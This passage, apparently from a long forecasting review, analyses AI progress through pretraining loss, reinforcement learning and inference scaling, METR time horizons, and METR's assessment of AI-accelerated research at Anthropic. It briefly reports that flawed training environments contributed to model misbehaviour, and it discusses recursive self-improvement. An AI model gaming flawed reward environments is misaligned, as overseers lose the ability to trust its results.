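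Three METR researchers suggested an explanation on 5 December, in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. Models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, and improving that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. On this view, longer thinking drove OpenAI's progress while the loss was flat, and better base models contributed more in 2026, so overall progress continued at a steady rate. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is correct, neither curve alone is a safe basis for a forecast.

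Ivanov's data on 19 open-weight reasoning models give a rough estimate of how much pretraining contributes. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He predicted each model's ECI from its release date and its base model's loss, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and the fit explained 90% of the variation. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 ECI points a year, compared with 6.9 points a year among models with the same loss, so slightly under half of the improvement was associated with lower loss. Ivanov's error range for that share is 25% to 65%, and he isn't sure that the result applies to closed models. Lower loss can also come from better data or methods, so the estimate covers pretraining as a whole, not just size.

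In *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), Pachocki links particular abilities to levels of loss. He says that productive chain-of-thought reasoning arrived at about GPT-4's level of loss, and that OpenAI saw the "emergence of transformative capabilities in fields like cybersecurity and mathematics" when loss fell below 0.8. He expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70.

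If the loss kept falling at METR's faster rate, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to that range in about five to six months, or in roughly three years at the slower rate. A forecaster who trusts the curve can therefore say something about when the next level will arrive, but little about what a model at that level will be able to do. Pachocki matched the earlier levels to abilities only after OpenAI had seen the models. As the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The models below 0.8 had also been through more post-training than GPT-4, so the lower loss may not explain all of their gains.

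### How much room is left

The table below roughly estimates what further scaling would require, using the corrected Chinchilla formula. The first row uses Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute, and every row assumes 20 training tokens per parameter. The losses apply to DeepMind's training text and aren't comparable with OpenAI's losses.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens | Calculated loss | Gain from ten times the compute |
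| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 0.42 trillion | 8.4 trillion | 1.900 | |
| $2.1 \times 10^{26}$ | 1.3 trillion | 26 trillion | 1.872 | 0.028 |
| $2.1 \times 10^{27}$ | 4.2 trillion | 84 trillion | 1.854 | 0.018 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss that remains above the floor, so each gain is about a third smaller than the one before. Small gains in average loss can still matter a lot for particular abilities. How soon the gains run out depends on the floor, which nobody knows for OpenAI's test set. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki himself lists the unknown floor among the problems with using loss as a measure.

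Developers can add compute only as fast as they can build data centres. In a 2025 comment under *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a reader predicted that training compute would keep growing at its recent pace until 2026, when individual AI companies would have campuses that draw a gigawatt of power, such as OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas. The period covered by that forecast has now ended, and the comment gives no growth rate for 2027 or later. Pretraining also has to share chips with reinforcement learning, which the same commenter judged had almost caught up with pretraining in scale for xAI's Grok 4 model.

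The supply of text could also limit the gains. A model trained with a hundred times GPT-4's compute would need ten times as much text for the best balance of text and parameters, or 84 trillion tokens in this calculation. A developer without that much new text could repeat what it has, but the Chinchilla formula assumes fresh text, so the gains should be smaller than the table implies. The developer could instead put more of the compute into parameters, but departing from the best balance would also reduce the gains.

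The cost of a training run rises about tenfold with each row, before any savings on hardware. Larger models also cost more to use. In a standard design, the computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model with 3.2 times as many parameters costs about 3.2 times as much to run for an answer of the same length. The developer pays this extra cost for as long as people use the model, but pays for training only once. Developers can reduce the cost of use by activating only part of the network for each token, or by training a smaller model on more text per parameter than the ideal ratio.

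Better methods would ease all of these limits, because they lower the loss without more compute or a bigger model. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. If that happens, a forecast based only on planned data centres would underestimate the next base models.

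## How much came from reinforcement learning and longer thinking, and how far can they go?

Mowshowitz notes on Don't Worry About the Vase that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved from 2023 to late 2025, so most of its progress in those years must have come from post-training and from letting models think for longer. Researchers disagree about how much each contributed. The split affects costs, because longer thinking makes every answer more expensive.

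### How reasoning training works

Reasoning training starts with a model that can already solve some problems by writing out its working. The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with numerical answers or coding tasks with tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and the program gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The cycle repeats with the updated model.

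In one common version, the size of the adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the others at the same problem:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ and $\bar{r}$ is the average reward. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so $A_i$ is 0.75 for each right attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The developer therefore needs problems that the model solves some of the time, and has to find harder ones as the model improves.

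The same process teaches a model to use more inference compute. Checking a result or dropping a bad approach takes extra tokens, but training makes these habits more common if they lead to the right answer more often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in tests by Epoch AI. Turning on 3.7 Sonnet's "extended thinking" setting multiplied the number of tokens by another 10 to 20.

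The amount of reinforcement learning varies enormously between models. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning, which has 14 billion parameters, for 90 rounds of 64 problems, with eight attempts per problem. If an attempt averaged 10,000 tokens, the model generated about 460 million tokens, and Epoch AI estimates that this stage used less than 0.01% as much compute as pretraining. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model about as good as OpenAI's o1, generated roughly 2 trillion tokens, using about 20% as much compute as pretraining its base model. Phi-4-reasoning needed so little partly because Microsoft had first trained it on worked solutions from another reasoning model.

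### GPT-4o and o3

The gap between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's second major reasoning model, is the clearest example of what this training can do. According to oaoage, their losses were almost identical, at about 0.904 and 0.902, but GPT-4o scored 127 on AECI and o3 scored 149. That 22-point gain is more than twice what GPT-4.5 gained over GPT-4o from larger pretraining.

AECI is Anthropic's internal index, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), so its scores differ slightly from those on Epoch AI's ECI. On the ECI, o3 scores about 147. Epoch AI found that the best models without reasoning training improved by about 6 points a year, so gaining 22 points would have taken them more than three and a half years.

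Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to oaoage.

But an equal loss doesn't prove that two models share a base model. Epoch AI thinks o3 may have come from GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o. OpenAI also trained o3 to use tools. The 22 points therefore measure everything OpenAI did after pretraining, plus the extra thinking o3 does during the test. Longer thinking can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI says o3 does better than o1 at the same cost and speed.

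### Training or longer thinking?

A reasoning model can beat its base model by doing better with the same number of tokens or by making good use of many more. The philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate these effects by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which he assumes was 3.7's base model. He found that 3.7's score rose by about the same number of points each time the number of tokens it wrote doubled. He used this trend to estimate what 3.7 would score with as few tokens as 3.6.

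On level 5 problems, the hardest in MATH, 3.7 would have beaten 3.6 by 6 percentage points if their responses had been the same length. Writing up to 30 times as much added another 28 points.

| Benchmark | Gain at the same length, in points | Further gain from longer reasoning, in points | Share from longer reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
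| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

These shares are a better guide to running costs than to what caused the gain, because the 28 points required both the extra tokens and the training that made them useful. Ord agrees in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that reinforcement learning made the longer reasoning possible. The evidence is also thin, since it covers only one pair of models from one company on three benchmarks. Anthropic may have changed other things between the two versions. If it did, some of the gain at the same length came from those changes, and reinforcement learning's direct share was even smaller.

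Epoch AI used the same two models and found a roughly even split. It gave training the credit for the whole difference between 3.6 and 3.7 with extended thinking turned off. But 3.7 writes more than 3.6 even then, and Ord counts the benefit of those tokens as longer reasoning. Epoch AI also measured the gains in compute instead of percentage points. It first fitted a curve of benchmark scores against pretraining compute for a family of models, then used the curve to find how much compute an ordinary model would need to match the reasoning model:

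$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{\text{pretraining compute needed to match the reasoning model}}{\text{compute actually used for the base model}}$$

From GPT-4o to o1, the gain on GPQA Diamond was equivalent to using about 9 times as much training compute. Estimates across the OpenAI and Anthropic models mostly fell between 1 and 100 times, with a central value of about 10. On a logarithmic scale, a 10-fold gain is a little over half of the 67-fold increase in training compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the compute. The estimated gain depends on how long the tester lets the model think, as well as on the training. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement, while scores on most of the rest rose by more than five points.

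### What more reinforcement learning buys

Ord's most pessimistic estimate about further scaling is that multiplying reinforcement learning compute by $R$ has about the same effect as multiplying inference compute by $\sqrt{R}$. The estimate is based on two charts that OpenAI published when it announced o1, showing scores on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. Scores rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times the reinforcement learning compute. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take about 10,000 times the compute.

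Later models roughly fit this rule. OpenAI's chart for o3 shows scores on another version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute grew 10,000-fold. OpenAI used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score, close to the $1/\sqrt{10}$ that the rule predicts. GPT-5 also needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two benchmarks, but that is weaker support because OpenAI hasn't said how much reinforcement learning it used for GPT-5.

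These poor returns have hardly mattered so far, because reinforcement learning started out as a tiny part of training compute. The next table shows what happens as reinforcement learning compute grows, with pretraining compute set at 1.

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Increase over the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
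| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Each row gives roughly the same benefit as tripling the tokens, but the training compute required rises from 9% more in the first row to more than nine times as much in the last. xAI's chart at the July 2025 launch of Grok 4 suggested that it was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In November 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He expected that scaling reinforcement learning by 10 or 100 times would bring perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning, and that further gains would then no longer be possible with little extra compute.

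Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the 10,000-fold figure rests on slopes read from a few points on company charts. It also objects, less convincingly, that the charts have no numbers on the compute axis; OpenAI later published a version with relative numbers that confirm the 100-fold range. A more serious objection is that better algorithms can make the slope steeper. In one experiment, a newer reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of an older one, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. If OpenAI doubled its slope, 100 times as much reinforcement learning would improve performance as much as 100 times the inference compute, and Ord's penalty would disappear.

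The exchange rate also applies only to tasks on which both kinds of compute help. Epoch AI notes that further reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that earlier ones couldn't do with any amount of thinking. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found a similar limit for training compute in general. Scores stopped improving beyond a certain number of tokens, and models trained with more compute scored higher at every inference budget. A developer that used a tenth of the training compute needed about 25 times as much inference compute to compensate, and even more on long, hard tasks.

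Longer reasoning can also feed back into training. A developer can let a model think for a long time, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train the next model to reach them with fewer tokens. The next model can then think for longer, and the process can repeat. The *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* describes this loop as a possible form of recursive self-improvement. If it works well, a later model will get some of the 28 points that Ord assigns to longer reasoning without having to reason for longer. Results from one pair of Claude models can't establish how much of the benefit carries over.

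Even with a better algorithm, a developer could run short of good training problems. 凤凰网 reports Kaplan as saying that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks with their own scoring), and that there is evidence flawed ones contributed to recent incidents of misbehaviour. Longer tasks also take more compute to learn from, because an attempt can use hundreds of thousands of tokens and still yield only a single score. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

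### Can anyone afford the thinking?

If most gains require more tokens, the best models could eventually be no cheaper to use than human workers. Ord worries that the cost of METR's longest tasks may be growing faster than the time horizon, which would make the best agents less competitive with people over time.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) responds that the cost per job can rise because models are doing larger jobs. Suppose a model spends $3 on a job that a person would do for $100, and its successor spends $30 on a job that a person would do for $1,000. The cost per job has grown tenfold, but the model still costs 3% as much as the person. If the successor needed $30 for the original $100 job, the gain would depend on spending more for the same work, which can't continue for long. Redwood suspects that most progress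 in 2025 did not depend on spending more for the same work, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Redwood's charts use made-up data to illustrate the argument, but METR's public records support it. Successful runs on tasks about as long as a model's time horizon typically cost about 3% of what a human would cost, and this share didn't rise from one leading model to the next. Time horizons grew almost as fast when only runs costing less than 1/32 of the human price counted as successes. Models probably succeed more often on cheap tasks, so 3% may be too low for ordinary work. This bias would distort the trend only if it had grown over time.

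Part of Ord's higher estimate comes from how he calculated hourly costs. He divided the largest budget a model might need for any task by the model's time horizon. GPT-5 needed a limit of over $10 per task to reach a horizon between one and two hours, because a few successes on much longer tasks pushed the average up. Its successful runs on tasks of one to two hours typically cost $1.29.

The price of an ability also falls quickly after a model first reaches it. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in April 2025. GPT-5.2 wrote about 5 million to reach the same score that December. GPT-5.2 charges more per token, so Epoch AI calculates that the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that prices overall fall five to ten times a year, but warns that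 small models trained to imitate larger ones may look better on benchmarks than in real use. High running costs may delay the wide use of a new ability by a year or two, but they are unlikely to prevent it.

### The predicted slowdown

In 2025, Epoch AI predicted that the fast growth in compute used for reasoning training would soon end. OpenAI had increased this compute tenfold between o1 and o3, released four months apart. Starting from DeepSeek-R1's $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, tenfold growth every three to five months would reach $10^{26}$ FLOP, about the size of the largest training runs, in roughly seven to eleven months. After that, reinforcement learning compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. Epoch AI thought progress in reasoning might slow as well.

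The prediction about compute has almost certainly come true. If OpenAI had kept increasing its reinforcement learning compute as fast as it did between o1 and o3, it would now be using about 100,000 times as much as it did for o3, far more than any company's data centres could supply. Judging by Grok 4, xAI appears to have reached the crossover within months of the prediction. No leading developer has published enough to show how fast its reinforcement learning has grown since.

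Progress has not slowed, however. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. This doesn't refute Ord, who expected one or two more jumps. Base models also began improving faster in 2026, so better pretraining could be making up for weaker returns from reinforcement learning.

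Developers may also have started large-scale reasoning training at different times. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's best ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The comment suggests that each change came when the company began this training at scale. If so, Anthropic's rapid progress in 2026 is weak evidence of how much a company that started a year earlier still has to gain.

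### Why the ECI did not bend

In the note of 5 December, METR researchers think a shift from longer thinking to better base models may explain why the ECI kept rising steadily in 2026 while OpenAI's loss fell faster. Techkoll reports that the ECI lets models use output tokens flexibly. Its scores therefore combine both sources of progress and can hide such a shift.

For example, suppose that OpenAI's models gained 14 points a year throughout. In a hypothetical split, better base models might have contributed 3 points and better use of tokens 11 in 2025, then 9 and 5 in 2026. The contribution from base models would have tripled without any change in the total.

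This works only if gains from token use slow down just as gains from pretraining speed up. That would be quite a coincidence if the two were unrelated. They could be linked if OpenAI moved chips and researchers from reinforcement learning back to pretraining. The diminishing returns Ord predicted could also have arrived at about the same time. There is no public evidence that either happened.

A direct test would give old and new OpenAI models the same small token limit. If METR's researchers are right, scores under that limit should have risen slowly in 2024 and 2025, then faster in 2026. The closest existing evidence comes from WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three other measures around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on WeirdML. This only weakly supports the hypothesis, because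 WeirdML restricts attempts and tools more than thinking, and Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier scores for comparison.

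## Has progress sped up, and is AI doing AI research the cause?

AI progress has sped up since 2024 on most measures that go back far enough to tell, but the cause is harder to establish. In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. However, METR couldn't publish most of its best evidence, and the spread of reasoning training could explain much of the same data.

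### How METR estimates a time horizon

To measure how long its tasks take people, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The professionals don't know the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that might take a new hire two hours. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR counts only whether it succeeds, not how long it takes.

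For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta_j \log_2 t$$

Here $p_j(t)$ is the chance that model $j$ completes a task that takes a person $t$ minutes. A more capable model has a higher $\alpha_j$, and $\beta_j$ sets how quickly success falls each time the task length doubles. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the time horizon is

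$$H_j = 2^{\alpha_j/\beta_j}$$

With invented values of 4.2 for $\alpha_j$ and 0.6 for $\beta_j$, the horizon is $2^7$, or 128 minutes. The same curve gives the model an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 26 minutes and a 24% chance on tasks of eight hours.

At a model's 50% horizon, its success rate averages 50% across tasks but can vary widely from one task to the next. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

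To find the trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line:

$$\log_2 H = a + \frac{T}{d}$$

$T$ is the release date and $d$ is the doubling time. The method estimates the horizons without using release dates, so it does not force the growth to be exponential.

### From seven months to 3.6

METR first estimated in March 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. Time horizons grow about threefold in a year at the first rate and tenfold at the second.

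Several estimates in between already showed faster growth. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to then. The estimated doubling times became shorter still when METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January.

| Source | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
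| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR, 170 tasks | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, 170 tasks | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| METR, 228 tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, 170 tasks | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| METR, 228 tasks | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues, newer and harder tasks | Reported November 2026 | About 110 days | 10 times |

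The choice of tasks affects the trend. With the larger set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

The November figure is also no faster than the rate METR had already measured for the period since 2024. This comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but it suggests that growth in the time horizon sped up around 2024 and has kept roughly the same pace since. It gives little support to a further speed-up across the industry in 2026.

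### How sturdy is the trend?

METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimate of any single horizon. METR treats its human times as exact, so ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in them. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

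This makes sense on a logarithmic scale. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles, and the whole line moves up without getting steeper. Only an error that varies with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by having stronger people attempt the harder tasks, though outsiders can't test this. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than METR's estimate.

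Measurements are least reliable for long tasks. In January 2026, METR had human timings for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable on that set of tasks. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on the harder tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used.

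A different problem is whether equal steps on METR's chart are equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results for 26 models on the 228 tasks, replacing the straight-line relationship with a flexible curve $f$ that can only rise or stay level:

$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

The fitted curve $f$ is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. On all twelve scoring measures, the flexible curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the straight line did.

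This has little effect on the recent trend. The leading models passed 30 minutes by early 2025, and the relationship above that point was nearly linear. Nguyen and Fithian also found that their estimates of each model's underlying ability, suitably rescaled, almost reproduced METR's chart, so the chart may track ability well even where its unit of human minutes is misleading. But they warn that longer tasks could contain another flat stretch. If so, a model's horizon could jump from, say, 40 hours to 400 with only a modest improvement in the model.

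### One break, or steady acceleration?

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and another based on WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier models, from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and then checked how well each predicted the models of the following six months.

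On the three measures that sped up (all but WeirdML), separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit the data best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump in 2024 and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. This result held whether Epoch AI used only record-setting models or all the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

However, some smoothly accelerating curves predicted the scores nearly as well. The difference matters for forecasting because two straight lines mean that progress changed pace once and then held steady, whereas a smoothly accelerating curve means it will keep getting faster. Epoch AI's data can't settle which is right. The three measures also consist largely of programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best.

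AI is very unlikely to have caused the 2024 break, because models at the time could do very little research. The argument that AI is speeding up its own development is about a later change at Anthropic.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures.

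METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Some news coverage made a broader claim, such as AP's (2026) report that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR says the link between scores on such tasks and wider real-world ability is uncertain.

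The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's AECI scores. METR calculates that they have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

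METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, other causes alone would have raised it by about 20%. If the pace is only 1.3 times the old rate, AI would have added about a quarter of the old rate, and if it has tripled, 1.6 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, so most of the effect must come from people working with AI. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

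Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

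Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published scores. He may well be right, but METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure about it.

### A jump or a faster pace?

Some of Anthropic's apparent acceleration may be a single jump. Claude Mythos Preview, introduced in 2026, scored far above Anthropic's earlier models, and leaks suggested that it belonged to a new, larger class. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis on the Forecasting AI Futures blog, raises the possibility that extra compute produced the jump and that progress will slow again as compute returns to its trend. It also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which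 would inflate their scores.

Mowshowitz accepts that public models alone could show one jump at Mythos and no other change of pace, but he thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a change in slope, and found that the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the slope before. A jump would therefore explain only part of METR's 1.9, though dprkay adds that the error bars are large enough that the pattern could be noise.

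The timing also makes the speed-up hard to explain by AI alone. A new model can't speed up research until researchers have learned to use it well, and their work then takes months to reach the next model. dprkay points out that the acceleration would have to start with Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, because Mythos came too late. Researchers' use of Opus 4.5 can't explain that model's own score. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. Hiring may be one of them, since two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mention it.

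### Can AI speed up research this much?

An experiment can measure AI's help more directly than a trend line can. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 matched the Opus group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

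This is good evidence that newer models help more, but only on one task with a clear score. It compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how fast people would have worked without AI. It also counts hours of human work, while much of AI research consists of waiting for experiments to run. If human work took up half of a project and AI made that half 1.8 times as fast, the whole project would go only about 1.3 times as fast:

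$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/1.8} \approx 1.29$$

Measures of output can exaggerate gains in the same way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Data from inside other companies also suggest smaller effects. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI and Google with the length implied by the ECI and METR's trend. The implied length was 33 times the actual length at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. Some gap is expected because messy work inside a company is harder than METR's self-contained tasks, but Naam also found that the gap was widening. If so, when benchmark scores start rising twice as fast, research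 may speed up by much less.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. This shows that a company can hand most of its coding to AI without progressing faster. Google's position became less clear in late November, when The News International reported that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

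### The rival explanation

nostalgebraist's suggestion that each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reasoning training, needs no AI researchers at all. It would make Anthropic's doubling a delayed version of a change that had already happened at OpenAI.

This would explain why METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes all developers, because some of them had already sped up during the earlier period. METR's finding on compute doesn't rule it out, since a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without its total growing any faster. The unreleased models that Mowshowitz cites don't rule it out either, because they are evidence against a single jump in ability, not against a single change in pace.

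The explanation has two weak points. First, Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, months before its scores began rising faster, so the explanation depends on when Anthropic started this training at scale, which isn't public. Second, Anthropic's pretraining loss also seems to have fallen somewhat faster in 2026. Reasoning training can't directly lower a base model's loss, so something else must have improved as well, and AI assistance is one candidate.

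Both explanations could be partly right. A switch to large-scale reasoning training could have started Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025, and AI assistance could have added to it during 2026. This combination fits METR's account of the timing better than either cause alone, but the public evidence is too limited to say how much each contributed.

### What would settle it

The explanations imply different future rates of progress. dprkay reads METR's chart as showing Anthropic's scores rising by about 29 AECI points a year, which implies about 15 a year before the speed-up. If larger models caused a temporary jump, the pace should fall back towards 15. If Anthropic sped up once by adopting reasoning training, the pace should stay near 29 and then decline as that training becomes too expensive to keep scaling. If AI assistance is the main cause, the pace should rise above 29 as researchers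 use better models.

Even then, the rise might not continue for long. Davidson describes a loop in which better models do more research labour, which increases total research effort and leads to better models. He thinks a doubling in speed rules out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would cancel most of the benefit of extra labour, but that the shortage could still limit progress later. If AI labour contributed little to the faster progress, Davidson argues, then a given amount of research effort must have become more productive than he had thought.

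OpenAI is the best test case because it adopted reasoning training first and its researchers use AI heavily. If AI assistance is powerful, OpenAI's scores should start rising faster a second time, without another change in training method. Techkoll reports that the ECI didn't start rising faster when OpenAI's loss began falling faster in early 2026. This is slight evidence against a powerful effect from AI assistance, though the effect may take longer to show.

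Companies could make the test much more informative by publishing when they scaled up reinforcement learning and when their researchers first got access to each model. Larger trials like METR's would also help, especially if they included a group working without AI and tasks that require waiting for costly experiments. The most useful figure would be how much compute a company needed each year to reach the same score or loss, because it would separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted them.

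## How general are the gains in reasoning?

Language models are improving at nearly everything researchers measure, but at very different rates. They have improved fastest at mathematics and programming, and they still do worse than skilled people at work that depends on judgment. Whether they will improve at a new task depends on what is causing the gains.

One reading is that models have a single broad ability, which rises from one model to the next and which every benchmark measures imperfectly. Another is that developers train models in a great many separate skills, and scores rise together because every large company works on all of them at once. A third is that ability rises mainly where a program can check the answer, because reasoning training needs something to reward. These readings make different predictions about a task unlike anything developers have trained models to do:

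| Reading | New task with a checkable answer | New task that needs judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
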